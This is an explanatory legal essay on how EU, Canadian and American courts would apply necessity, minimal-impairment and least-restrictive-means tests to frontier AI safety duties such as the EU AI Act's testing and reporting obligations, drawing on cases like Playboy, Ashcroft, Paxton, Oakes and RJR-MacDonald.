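# Minimal impairment and proportionality: how Canadian, European and American courts would review AI safety duties

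## Frontier-model duties and the steps of judicial review

Courts that review a law limiting a right often ask whether a milder law would have achieved the same aim. Canadian courts call this question minimal impairment, and European courts call it necessity. American courts, under their strictest test, ask whether the law is the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. In each place, the question is one part of a longer inquiry into whether the state can justify the limit.

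Suppose the law requires the developer of a very capable AI model to test, before release, whether the model can do dangerous things, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into computer networks unaided. The tests cost money and delay the product. The developer objects that a milder rule would be enough, such as letting each company test in its own way, or letting it release the model and report any trouble that follows. The legislature replies that a report after the fact comes too late for a harm nobody can undo. A court then has to decide who is right, or how far to trust the legislature's answer.

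The European Union already has a duty of this kind in force. American and Canadian courts will never rule on a European regulation, so the comparison is with how they would review a hypothetical law with the same content, enacted by Congress, an American state or the Canadian Parliament.

### What the AI Act requires

Chapter V of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Every provider (the Act's word for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) has some basic duties. Providers of models with systemic risk have several more, which are the core of what people call frontier-model duties. The definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models and significantly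 affect the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

Whether a model falls in this class depends on its capabilities, which are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. According to the text in force since 27 July 2026, reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A chip that performs 10^15 of them a second, about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, would need more than 300 years to reach that total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are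 equivalent, and it must adjust the threshold when technical progress requires.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. Computation measures the effort that went into a model and gives little direct evidence of danger, so a fixed threshold will include some harmless models. Letting their providers contest the classification makes the rule easier to defend as necessary in judicial review.

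Article 53 sets the duties that apply to everyone. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own products the information they need, subject to the protection of trade secrets;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes honouring the opt-outs of rightsholders who don't want their works mined for data;
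- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for AI.

Only the summary is public, and the authorities must keep the rest confidential. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties unless the model carries systemic risk, but the copyright policy and the summary are still required of them. Article 54 also requires providers outside the Union to appoint a representative inside it.

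Article 55 sets out the heavier duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level from developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intrusion.

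Article 55 doesn't specify when the testing must happen. Recital 114 in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints alongside the article, emphasises evaluation before a model first reaches the market. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties, so a developer could still dispute how much testing the law requires before release and how much may follow. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service has generally placed the model on the market too. There is an exception for purely internal uses, but it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

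Under the chapter, a provider runs the tests, judges the results and releases the model without needing a licence or any other permission. Government lawyers would surely point to this, since licensing is the obvious harsher alternative that the legislature passed over.

### The code of practice

Phrases such as "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" are imprecise, and much of the detail comes from a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories to the safety chapter agree to examine four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They also agree to give the AI Office a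 report on each model explaining how they assessed and reduced its risks.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, complaining of "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the Act and has to show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. Signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until the European standards bodies produce a harmonised (official technical) standard. Unlike following the code, following such a standard carries a legal presumption of conformity.

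This arrangement makes it harder for a developer to argue for a milder duty. If the developer objects to a particular testing method, the Act already allows another one, provided it is adequate. The developer can answer that this choice has little practical value, because a company that hasn't signed the code has to guess what the Commission will accept and risks a fine if it guesses wrong. The strength of that answer depends on how the Commission treats companies that don't sign, and there is little enforcement practice so far.

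The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, but changed only one paragraph of the provisions on general-purpose models, Article 56(6). The Commission could previously approve a code of practice by a formal implementing act. Now it assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the assessment. According to Recital 41, formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect". Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, but the same recital makes clear that providers can rely on a code the Commission has found adequate.

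### Dates and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the 2026 amendments did not suspend the duties or defer either date.

The Commission could not enforce the chapter for the first year, but its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The rules apply wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, so the burden a court has to weigh includes possible fines as well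 as the cost of running tests.

### What counts as a limit, and who has to justify it

A law limits a right when it stops people from doing something the right protects, makes doing it substantially harder, or forces them to do something the right would let them refuse. Such a law can still be lawful because most rights allow justified limits, and the argument in court is usually about the justification.

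A claimant must first identify a right that the duty limits, and the three systems differ in the rights they offer. A duty to test a model requires money and time but leaves the developer free to speak. In Europe, the developer can invoke the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU Charter protects. The Canadian Charter contains no such right, and American courts review ordinary business regulation very leniently. A duty to publish makes a company speak, and all three systems protect freedom of expression. Courts might therefore apply a demanding test to some duties in a statute while barely reviewing others.

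Once the claimant has shown that a law limits a right, the burden of justification generally moves to the state. Canada has the clearest rule. The government must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. In the United States, the government bears the burden under strict scrutiny and under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test that requires a close fit between the law and its aim. If no specially protected right is at stake, the burden stays with the challenger, who must rule out every conceivable rational basis for the law, which is close to impossible.

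The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, presumes that EU legislation is valid, and the party challenging it has to prove otherwise. But the institutions can't rely on the presumption alone. In *Spain v Council* (2006), a dispute over cotton subsidies, the Court annulled part of a regulation because the Council could not show that it had considered the relevant facts, including labour costs. A legislature that examines the relevant facts before it acts is therefore in a much better position to defend its law than one that has to reconstruct its reasons later.

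### The four steps

Proportionality review has four steps, and a law that fails any of them is not justified. First, the law's aim must be legitimate and important enough to justify limiting a right. Preventing mass casualties easily qualifies. Second, the law must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, even if only partly. A testing duty could fail this step if the available tests were so poor that regulators could learn nothing from them about how a model behaves once people use it. Third, the law must be necessary, so the court asks whether another measure would achieve the aim equally well while limiting the right less. Finally, the court weighs what the law achieves against how severely it limits the right.

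People often confuse necessity with the final balancing, and an everyday example helps to separate them. Suppose a library is losing books to theft and starts searching every reader's bag at the door. If magnetic tags in the books would catch just as many thieves without anyone opening a bag, the searches are unnecessary and the library should stop. If thieves have learned to peel off the tags and nothing else works as well as a search, the searches are necessary. They may still be disproportionate, because if the library loses only three paperbacks a year, saving them doesn't justify searching thousands of handbags.

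At the necessity step, a court asks whether a less burdensome measure would work equally well. Tags that stop half the thefts don't qualify, because they are less effective. For the developer in the opening example, reporting incidents after release would be less burdensome than testing beforehand, but it isn't an equally effective alternative if the purpose is to find the danger before anyone gets hurt. The developer has a better chance if it argues for a less burdensome method of testing before release. If that fails too, it can still argue at the final balancing that the danger is too remote or speculative to justify the expense.

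The 2026 amendments contain a small example of a legislature making this kind of argument in advance. They ban AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, and in recital 14 the European Union defends the bans as justified interferences with expression and business. It names the rights that the bans protect, then explains how narrow the bans are. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, and providers whose systems are not meant for such material need only take "reasonable and adequate" precautions. This is a fairly careful argument about necessity, but on the final balancing the EU only asserts that the interferences "are proportionate".

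American strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive means and has no separate final balancing step. Under the Oakes test, Canada's version of the four steps, courts allow the legislature a range of reasonable choices at the minimal impairment step, then weigh the law's benefits against its burdens. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter requires both necessity and proportionality, but the Court of Justice sometimes applies them strictly and sometimes strikes down a law only if it is "manifestly inappropriate", meaning plainly unsuited to its aim.

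### No ruling on the chapter so far

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the validity of the general-purpose AI chapter, and no pending challenge to it has come to light. The first two AI Act cases before the Court of Justice, C-806/24 and C-245/25, both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI (Smith, 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*). The questions in C-245/25, which EU Law Radar reproduces, include whether an expert's check of the machine's result satisfies that right and whether a national court may ask about provisions that do not yet apply.

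A developer can no longer challenge the chapter directly, because the time limit for an action to annul the Act ran out in 2024. Even within that limit, a private company would have struggled to show that general legislation concerned it individually. The likelier route is to challenge a Commission decision. A company that is fined can ask the EU's General Court to annul the fine and argue in the same proceedings that the rule behind it is invalid. No such decision exists yet. The Commission had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, though formal investigations may follow within weeks, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

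## The least-restrictive-means test in the United States

American courts look for a less restrictive alternative only when a law burdens a specially protected right. For an AI developer, that right will usually be freedom of speech under the First Amendment, which binds both Congress and the states. The developer has to show that the duty regulates speech. To get strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, it normally also has to show that the duty regulates speech based on its content.

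A developer who complains only that testing is slow and expensive will almost certainly lose. Courts review ordinary business regulation under the lenient "rational basis" test, which a rule can pass even if a cheaper one would have worked just as well. The Supreme Court was much stricter in the early twentieth century, when it struck down many labour and business laws in the name of freedom of contract, most famously a limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905). It abandoned that approach in the 1930s. According to Richard Fallon's *Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (2007), the modern strict scrutiny test appeared in the 1960s, when the justices wanted to protect certain rights firmly without returning to second-guessing economic policy.

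### Speech, content and conduct

Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech by its topic or message (Congressional Research Service, 2025). They typically apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate other aspects of speech, such as its time or place. When a law mainly regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally, courts sometimes apply intermediate scrutiny and sometimes a test close to rational basis.

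A statute that requires safety tests or protection against model theft regulates conduct, whereas one that prescribes the topics of a published report dictates the content of speech. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, courts apply strict scrutiny to laws of the second kind by default and use a milder test only if the speech is commercial. A duty to reduce risks is harder to classify. Better locks on a server room have nothing to do with speech, but training a model to refuse questions about pathogens changes what it tells its users.

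### How strict scrutiny works

The government must first identify a compelling interest. A testing duty makes mass casualties somewhat less likely, and courts have never settled whether the interest in such a case is preventing the harm or only reducing its likelihood. Fallon imagines a television programme that severely harms one child in 100,000, and a daytime ban that halves the number of victims. The interest could be described as "protecting children", which everyone finds compelling, or as sparing one child in 200,000, which some judges might not. A developer would want the court to use the narrower description.

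The challenger then proposes a less restrictive alternative. It has to be plausible, but it doesn't have to exist yet, and the challenger doesn't have to prove that it would work. The government must prove that the alternative would be less effective than the law, so it loses if nobody has compared the two.

If a statute prescribed particular tests for dangerous capabilities and a court applied strict scrutiny, a developer challenging it might propose that each company design its own tests and publish the results. The government would need evidence that company-designed tests miss dangers the prescribed ones catch, and it could not simply point out that some companies might do a poor job.

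### Two laws that failed

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), reproduced on FindLaw, concerned sex channels on cable television. Operators scrambled these channels for households that hadn't paid for them, but cheap scrambling let some of the pictures and sound through. Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 required operators either to block the channels completely in those households or to show them only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Most operators chose the night hours, so even households that wanted the channels couldn't watch them for two-thirds of the day. Between 30% and 50% of the viewing of adult channels had been before 10 p.m.

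The law failed because of section 504 of the same Act, which let any household ask its cable company to block a channel free of charge. The government had what looked like good evidence that this didn't work. During 14 months when section 504 operated alone, fewer than 0.5% of subscribers asked for a block. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, saw three possible explanations. Blocking on request might be ineffective, parents might not have known about it, or few homes might have had a problem serious enough to request it. Only the first would have saved section 505, and the evidence didn't establish it. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the Court held, "the tie goes to free expression". It accepted a better-publicised version of section 504 as a sufficient alternative, although no one had tried it.

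The government had also failed to measure the problem. Its expert estimated that 39 million homes, with 29.5 million children, could receive the stray signals, but nobody surveyed homes to find out how many did. Congress had added section 505 in a floor amendment, without a committee hearing. A legislature would improve its AI law's chances of surviving review by holding hearings and commissioning measurements before passing it.

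Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the alternative failed as a less restrictive means. Parents would have to discover what their children were watching, reach the cable company and wait for a device that might not work. If more than 6% of subscribers did so, the cost would drive Playboy off the air, and the alternative would then restrict more speech than the law it replaced.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) dealt with the Child Online Protection Act. The Act made it a crime for commercial websites to post sexual material "harmful to minors", punishable by a fine of $50,000 and up to six months in prison. Sites could defend themselves by showing that they had checked visitors' ages, for instance by credit card. The majority favored a less restrictive alternative, filtering software on the family computer. Filters didn't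 restrict adults without children, and they could also block foreign sites, which by one witness's estimate supplied 40% of the material. A commission set up by Congress scored filters at 6.5 or 7.4 for effectiveness, depending on the type, against 5.5 for credit-card checks. The government objected that Congress couldn't force parents to install filters, but the majority answered that Congress could encourage them to do so.

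Breyer, again in dissent, objected to the comparison because filters were already on sale when Congress acted, and children were still seeing pornography. He would have compared filters alone with filters plus age checks, and asked whether the checks added enough to justify their burden. The majority refused to use existing arrangements as the baseline, because almost any restriction adds something to them. Breyer replied that the government can't be expected to disprove "magic solutions", since judges don't have to work within a budget and can always imagine one.

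This dispute matters for frontier-model duties because leading developers already test their models voluntarily. Under the majority's approach, a developer could propose voluntary testing with government encouragement, and the state would have to prove that this is less effective than a legal duty. Under Breyer's approach, which lost both times by a single vote, the state could point to the dangers that remain despite voluntary testing and show that the duty reduces them.

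In *Ashcroft*, the Court left a preliminary injunction against the Act in place and sent the case back for trial, partly because the findings of fact were more than five years old and the number of internet hosts had since grown from about 37 million to 233 million. Lower courts then blocked the Act permanently, and it never took effect. Evidence about AI goes out of date even faster. By the time an appeal is heard, a less burdensome safeguard may have appeared, which helps the developer, or the models may have become more dangerous, which helps the state.

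### A law that survived

Speech restrictions occasionally pass strict scrutiny. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money. Lanell Williams-Yulee, who was running for a county court, had signed a letter asking for contributions. Chief Justice John Roberts applied strict scrutiny and warned that "it is the rare case" in which a state meets it, but five of the nine justices found that Florida had.

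The rule left candidates free to discuss any issue with anyone, advertise, and have a committee collect money for them (Justia, *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*, 2015). Williams-Yulee proposed two alternatives. One was to make judges step aside from cases involving their donors, but in some places that would have left too few judges. The other was to cap contributions, which would have done little about the impression a judge makes by asking for money in person. Roberts wrote that the rule had to be narrowly tailored, not "perfectly tailored".

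Florida wanted to protect public confidence in the courts, which is hard to measure, and the majority didn't require the kind of numbers the Court had demanded in *Playboy*. A government defending a frontier-model duty would cite this, since there are also few statistics on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The developer could reply that the justices were ruling on something they know at first hand, the reputation of courts, and that the Court demanded firmer proof of harm in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a case about violent video games.

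The decision also helps answer the objection that a law is too narrow. Florida still let candidates send thank-you notes to donors, but Roberts answered that a state need not deal with every part of a problem "in one fell swoop", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*. A legislature that regulates only the most capable models could give the same answer to a developer who objects that smaller models are left out.

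### The milder tests

Much of the argument over a frontier-model duty would be about avoiding strict scrutiny. The main levels of review are these:

| Test | Where courts use it | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that regulate speech by its content | Serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral speech rules and some rules on conduct | Advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
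| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Compulsory factual disclosures in commerce | Bear a reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without undue burden |
| Rational basis | Ordinary business regulation | Bear a rational relation to a legitimate aim |

Neither intermediate scrutiny nor the *Central Hudson* test requires the least restrictive means, although their wording sounds almost as demanding as that of strict scrutiny. *Central Hudson*, named after a 1980 case about an electricity company's advertising, requires only a reasonable fit between the law and its aim. A legislature can therefore choose a somewhat more restrictive rule than the mildest one that would work.

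The *Zauderer* test is even easier for the government to meet. It comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer whose advertisements promised "no fee" without mentioning that losing clients might owe court costs. The test covers only statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", a condition that has become harder to meet since *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018). The Supreme Court refused there to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion.

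Sokhansanj and Arnold trace the effects in later cases. In 2019 the federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones, reasoning that it didn't force shops to take sides in a heated political controversy. Scientific disagreement about a risk can now be enough to make a disclosure controversial, and courts have since struck down cancer warnings on that ground for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods.

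This creates a difficulty for AI safety reports, which may have to include opinions as well as facts. A company states a fact when it publishes its model's score on a biology test, but a statute that makes it publish an opinion on how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe forces it to take a position on a question that sharply divides experts. The appeals court has already applied strict scrutiny to two California reporting laws that required judgments about harmful or contested online content, one of them in *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

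Even a plainly factual disclosure may not get the easiest test. Some judges would confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, as in the original case. Partly for this reason, the trial judge in *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law on training data, applied *Central Hudson* instead. Sokhansanj and Arnold still think that AI transparency laws can survive. They advise legislators to ask for facts and to tie the disclosures to a product that people can buy or use.

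### What *Paxton* changed

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025) showed how much depends on the choice of test. Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The challengers relied on *Ashcroft*, where the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a similar-looking law and ruled against the government because filtering software was a plausible, less restrictive alternative. In *Paxton*, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. Since intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive means, the existence of filters was no longer decisive.

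Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that children have no right to see material that is obscene for minors, so the state may keep it from them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so. He concluded that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally. He distinguished the older cases because the laws in them banned the speech for adults too.

A government could try to extend this reasoning to AI. Some of what a dangerous model might produce, such as tailored help with a planned attack, has no constitutional protection, so the government could argue that a duty to prevent such output burdens the model's lawful answers only incidentally. But the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Constitutional Law Leading Case* expects the ruling to have limited impact, because no other kind of content is unprotected for minors and protected for adults. In the Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*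 (2025), one of the challengers' lawyers also reads the ruling as confined to that kind of content, though she had an interest in a narrow reading.

Another 2025 decision, *TikTok v. Garland*, may be more useful to governments. The Court assumed that a law forcing the sale of the app burdened speech, but it applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress's concern about Chinese access to users' data was unrelated to what users posted. A state could likewise justify a testing duty by what a model can do, such as break into a computer network without help, rather than by the views expressed in its output.

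### Fallon's three readings

Strict scrutiny itself is less uniform than its formula suggests. Fallon finds that judges have used the same words for three different inquiries.

On the strictest reading, the test is close to an absolute ban, and the government may limit a right only to avert a catastrophe or something near it. Justice Antonin Scalia's example, from a case about racial classifications, was briefly separating prisoners by race during a prison riot. Other decisions look more like weighted balancing, in which judges compare a law's benefits with its burdens but give somewhat more weight to the right. In 1977, for instance, the Court upheld a law that gave the government custody of Richard Nixon's presidential papers, though no disaster threatened. On a third reading, judges use the test to detect illicit motives, because they suspect that a legislature whose law fits its stated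 aim badly really wanted to silence someone.

The choice among these readings would affect an AI case. The most severe reading allows laws that prevent a catastrophe, so frontier-model duties may survive it more easily than its severity suggests. On the motive reading, a duty that applied to every developer above a capability threshold would look fairly innocent. The same duty would look more suspect if its sponsors had spent the debate criticizing chatbots' political bias.

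Fallon argues that the test makes most sense as proportionality review, at least for laws that reduce a risk without removing it. An alternative that restricts less speech will typically also be a little less effective. If judges strictly required alternatives to be equally effective, the government would nearly always win. So judges have to decide how much safety to give up for how much freedom. On this view, the majority and the dissent in *Ashcroft* disagreed about whether the extra protection for children was worth the burden on adults.

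He also points out that the Supreme Court has never clearly said whether a law survives review if it is the only effective way to prevent a disaster but also burdens many people who pose no danger. A threshold based on training computation could raise this problem, because it catches some harmless models too.

Fallon doesn't claim that American and foreign courts do the same thing, and he notes that South Africa's Constitutional Court rejected strict scrutiny as too rigid. Balancing also has less support in recent practice than he found in 2007. In *Paxton*, the majority insisted that strict scrutiny is nearly always fatal, and gave that as a reason not to apply it to an ordinary age check. Justices who think this way have an incentive to apply a milder test to laws they consider reasonable.

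### Do rules on AI regulate speech?

In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce, and that most current proposals trigger strict scrutiny and fail it. He relies partly on the public's right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court decided the case on the readers' rights alone, so Barthold thinks it doesn't matter that a chatbot has no rights of its own. He also compares developers to newspaper editors, because they select training data, set the model's objectives and decide what it will refuse to do.

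Some judges are unconvinced that AI output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her teenage son killed himself. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, writing that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case settled, so no appeals court ruled on the point. Justice Amy Coney Barrett has suggested that the Constitution may protect an automated system's choices only if they express a human being's choices. Barthold considers that requirement legally wrong and unworkable.

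His side of this argument is stronger when a law restricts what chatbots may discuss. A New York bill, for example, would bar them from giving substantive legal or medical advice, and several other bills would keep minors away from companion chatbots. If such laws didn't count as regulating speech, a government could also require models to praise its policies. But most frontier-model duties don't control what a model tells users. A company doesn't have to change its model's answers to the public in order to test whether the model can design a pathogen.

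Barthold's example closest to a frontier-model duty is a Utah law on therapy chatbots, which exposes companies to liability if they don't keep a detailed safety policy and records of how they trained the model. He fears that such paperwork would push companies to stop their chatbots from discussing feelings at all. To make the same objection to a frontier-model duty, a challenger would need evidence that testing for weapons knowledge makes models refuse legitimate questions about biology or chemistry.

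A developer could still argue that regulating how a company makes a model is a way of regulating what the model says. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, although the tax didn't mention content. It fell on the press alone, and an exemption for small users meant that only a few large publishers paid it. Frontier-model duties also fall on a few large companies. The state would answer that it chose them because their models have dangerous capabilities, and it would need evidence that the threshold tracks those capabilities.

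California requires companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Even Barthold accepts that the referral requirement could conceivably survive strict scrutiny, because it serves a compelling interest and reaches only people in crisis. He objects to also making the chatbot end the conversation, since the state could require the referral and let the person keep talking.

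## Minimal impairment in Canada

A Canadian court would reach the question of justification sooner than an American court, which would spend much of a case about AI duties deciding whether the law regulates speech and which test applies. The Canadian court would define expression very broadly and apply the Oakes test to almost any limit on it, so the government would have to explain why it hadn't chosen a milder law. But the Canadian Charter offers companies very little outside freedom of expression, so the government might never have to justify some frontier-model duties in this way.

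### The rights a developer could invoke

Section 2(b) of the Canadian Charter protects freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression. In *Irwin Toy v. Quebec* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the section covers nearly any non-violent activity by which someone tries to convey a meaning, including advertising. Parking a car normally conveys no meaning, but it counts as expression if an unmarried person parks in a space reserved for the spouses of government employees as a protest against the privilege.

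A developer must also show that the law limits its expression, and this depends partly on the law's purpose. The Court explained that a ban on handing out pamphlets limits expression even if the city only wants clean streets, because it singles out a way of communicating. A ban on littering, by contrast, deals only with the physical result, whatever anyone meant by it. To challenge a law like the littering ban, the claimant has to prove that it restricts expression in practice, and that this expression serves one of the values behind the freedom, such as the search for truth or participation in public life.

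A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities looks more like the littering ban. The developer would have to show that testing delays or changes the model's output. A duty to publish is easier to challenge, because the Court has held that freedom of expression includes the right to say nothing.

The Canadian Charter protects neither property nor the freedom to conduct a business. Section 7 protects "life, liberty and security of the person". The Court held in *Irwin Toy* that corporations can't rely on it themselves, although a company facing prosecution can still argue that the law is invalid. Section 8, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, does protect companies. A developer could invoke it against a regulator's demand for test records, but courts give regulators who inspect businesses more latitude than police who search homes.

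A duty to protect a model against theft would therefore probably face no Oakes review, so it would not matter how much the duty cost or whether a cheaper method would work as well. For duties of this kind, the Charter's narrow list of rights would help a Canadian government more than judicial deference would. Parliament also has a last resort that American legislatures lack. Under section 33 of the Charter, it can declare that a law will operate despite section 2(b), for renewable periods of up to five years.

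### "As little as possible"

The *Oakes* test is named after David Oakes, whom police caught with eight vials of hashish oil. Under the Narcotic Control Act, anyone in possession of a drug had to prove that they did not intend to sell it. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada found that this violated the presumption of innocence and set out how a government can justify limiting a right. One requirement is that the law impair the right "as little as possible".

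The judges in Oakes never reached the minimal impairment step. The law had already failed on rational connection, because having a small amount of a drug is poor evidence of an intention to sell it. According to *Section 1*, a commentary on the Oakes test, many observers were still surprised by how strict the step's wording was. It matched the American "least drastic means" test, which American courts kept for the most serious violations, but Canadian courts seemed ready to apply it to every limit on a right.

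The Court modified the strict version of the test within months, in *R. v. Edwards Books and Art* (1986), according to Simon Fraser University's summary. Ontario required shops to close on Sundays but exempted small ones that closed on Saturdays instead, provided they had no more than seven people serving customers and less than 5,000 square feet of selling space. Larger shops whose owners observed a Saturday sabbath had to close on both days. Chief Justice Brian Dickson, who had written the judgment in *Oakes*, asked whether the law limited the right as little as reasonably possible. He declined to raise the limits to eight employees or 6,000 square feet.

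A government would cite *Edwards Books* to defend a threshold such as the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP. Any number will be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer just above it can always argue that a slightly higher one would have been enough, but after that decision the argument has little chance of succeeding in Canada.

### Children's advertising

In *Irwin Toy*, the Court voted three to two to uphold a Quebec law that banned commercial advertising aimed at children under 13. It also explained when judges should defer to the legislature. When the state prosecutes someone, it is that person's sole opponent, and judges know enough about criminal justice to say with some confidence whether a milder law would be enough. When a legislature mediates between groups with competing claims, such as children and advertisers, it often has to act on conflicting research, so judges ask only whether it had a reasonable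 basis for concluding that the law limited the right as little as possible.

Quebec's evidence was strongest for young children, who often can't tell that an advertisement is trying to persuade them. Studies disagreed about the age at which children learn to recognize this, and some put it well below 13. The majority held that Quebec could make a reasonable choice within that range and need not protect only the most obviously vulnerable. It also accepted that milder measures existed, such as the industry's own code on advertising to children, which was followed elsewhere in Canada. But the majority thought that these measures served more modest aims than Quebec's, and that a legislature doesn't have to lower its aims just because a milder measure would achieve less ambitious ones.

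This reasoning would help a government respond to a developer who proposes voluntary testing. In September 2023 the Canadian government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, whose commitments include adversarial testing. Under the majority's approach in *Ashcroft*, an American government would have to prove that such a code is less effective than a legal duty. A Canadian government could rely on *Irwin Toy* and argue that it wants every capable model tested, including those whose developers are unwilling to sign the code.

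Frontier-model duties may not always belong in the deferential category. When a legislature imposes a testing duty backed by fines, it is mediating between developers and the people their models might harm, based on disputed science. If the same statute threatened executives with prison, the state would look more like the sole opponent of the accused, and the developer could ask for closer review.

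### Two tobacco laws

Six years later, the Court showed that deference has limits. The Tobacco Products Control Act of 1988 banned nearly all tobacco advertising in Canada and required health warnings on packets. Everyone accepted that smoking kills, but in *RJR-MacDonald v. Canada* (1995) the Court struck down the Act's central provisions by five votes to four.

In the leading judgment on this step, Justice Beverley McLachlin softened the test by allowing a law to pass if it falls within "a range of reasonable alternatives", even if a judge can think of one that fits the aim better. But the government still has to explain why it didn't choose a measure that was significantly less intrusive and equally effective. Ottawa had several such measures to choose from, including a ban on only "lifestyle" advertising, which associates smoking with glamour or adventure, or on only advertising aimed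 at young people. Either would have left companies free to tell adult smokers about prices, tar levels or new brands.

The government had studied alternatives to a total ban before it acted, but it withheld the results from the court. McLachlin found it hard not to infer that the results undermined its case. The warning requirement failed for a similar reason. Companies had to print the warnings without attributing them to the government, and the government never explained why attributed warnings would be less effective.

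Justice Gérard La Forest, dissenting, thought the majority asked too much. He argued that nobody fully understands why people start smoking, and that Parliament shouldn't have to wait for the social science to settle. A government defending AI duties would make much the same argument about how models behave. Courts differ in how much proof they require of a harm that hasn't happened yet, but in *RJR-MacDonald* the harm was already well documented, and the missing evidence was about the alternatives.

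The American Supreme Court struck down the cable television law in *Playboy* for a similar gap in the evidence, also by a single vote. Canadian judges describe their test in more forgiving language, but they too expect evidence that the legislature considered a milder measure and had a reason to reject it. If the federal government commissioned a study of whether developers' own tests find the same dangers as prescribed tests, it would have to be ready to publish the results.

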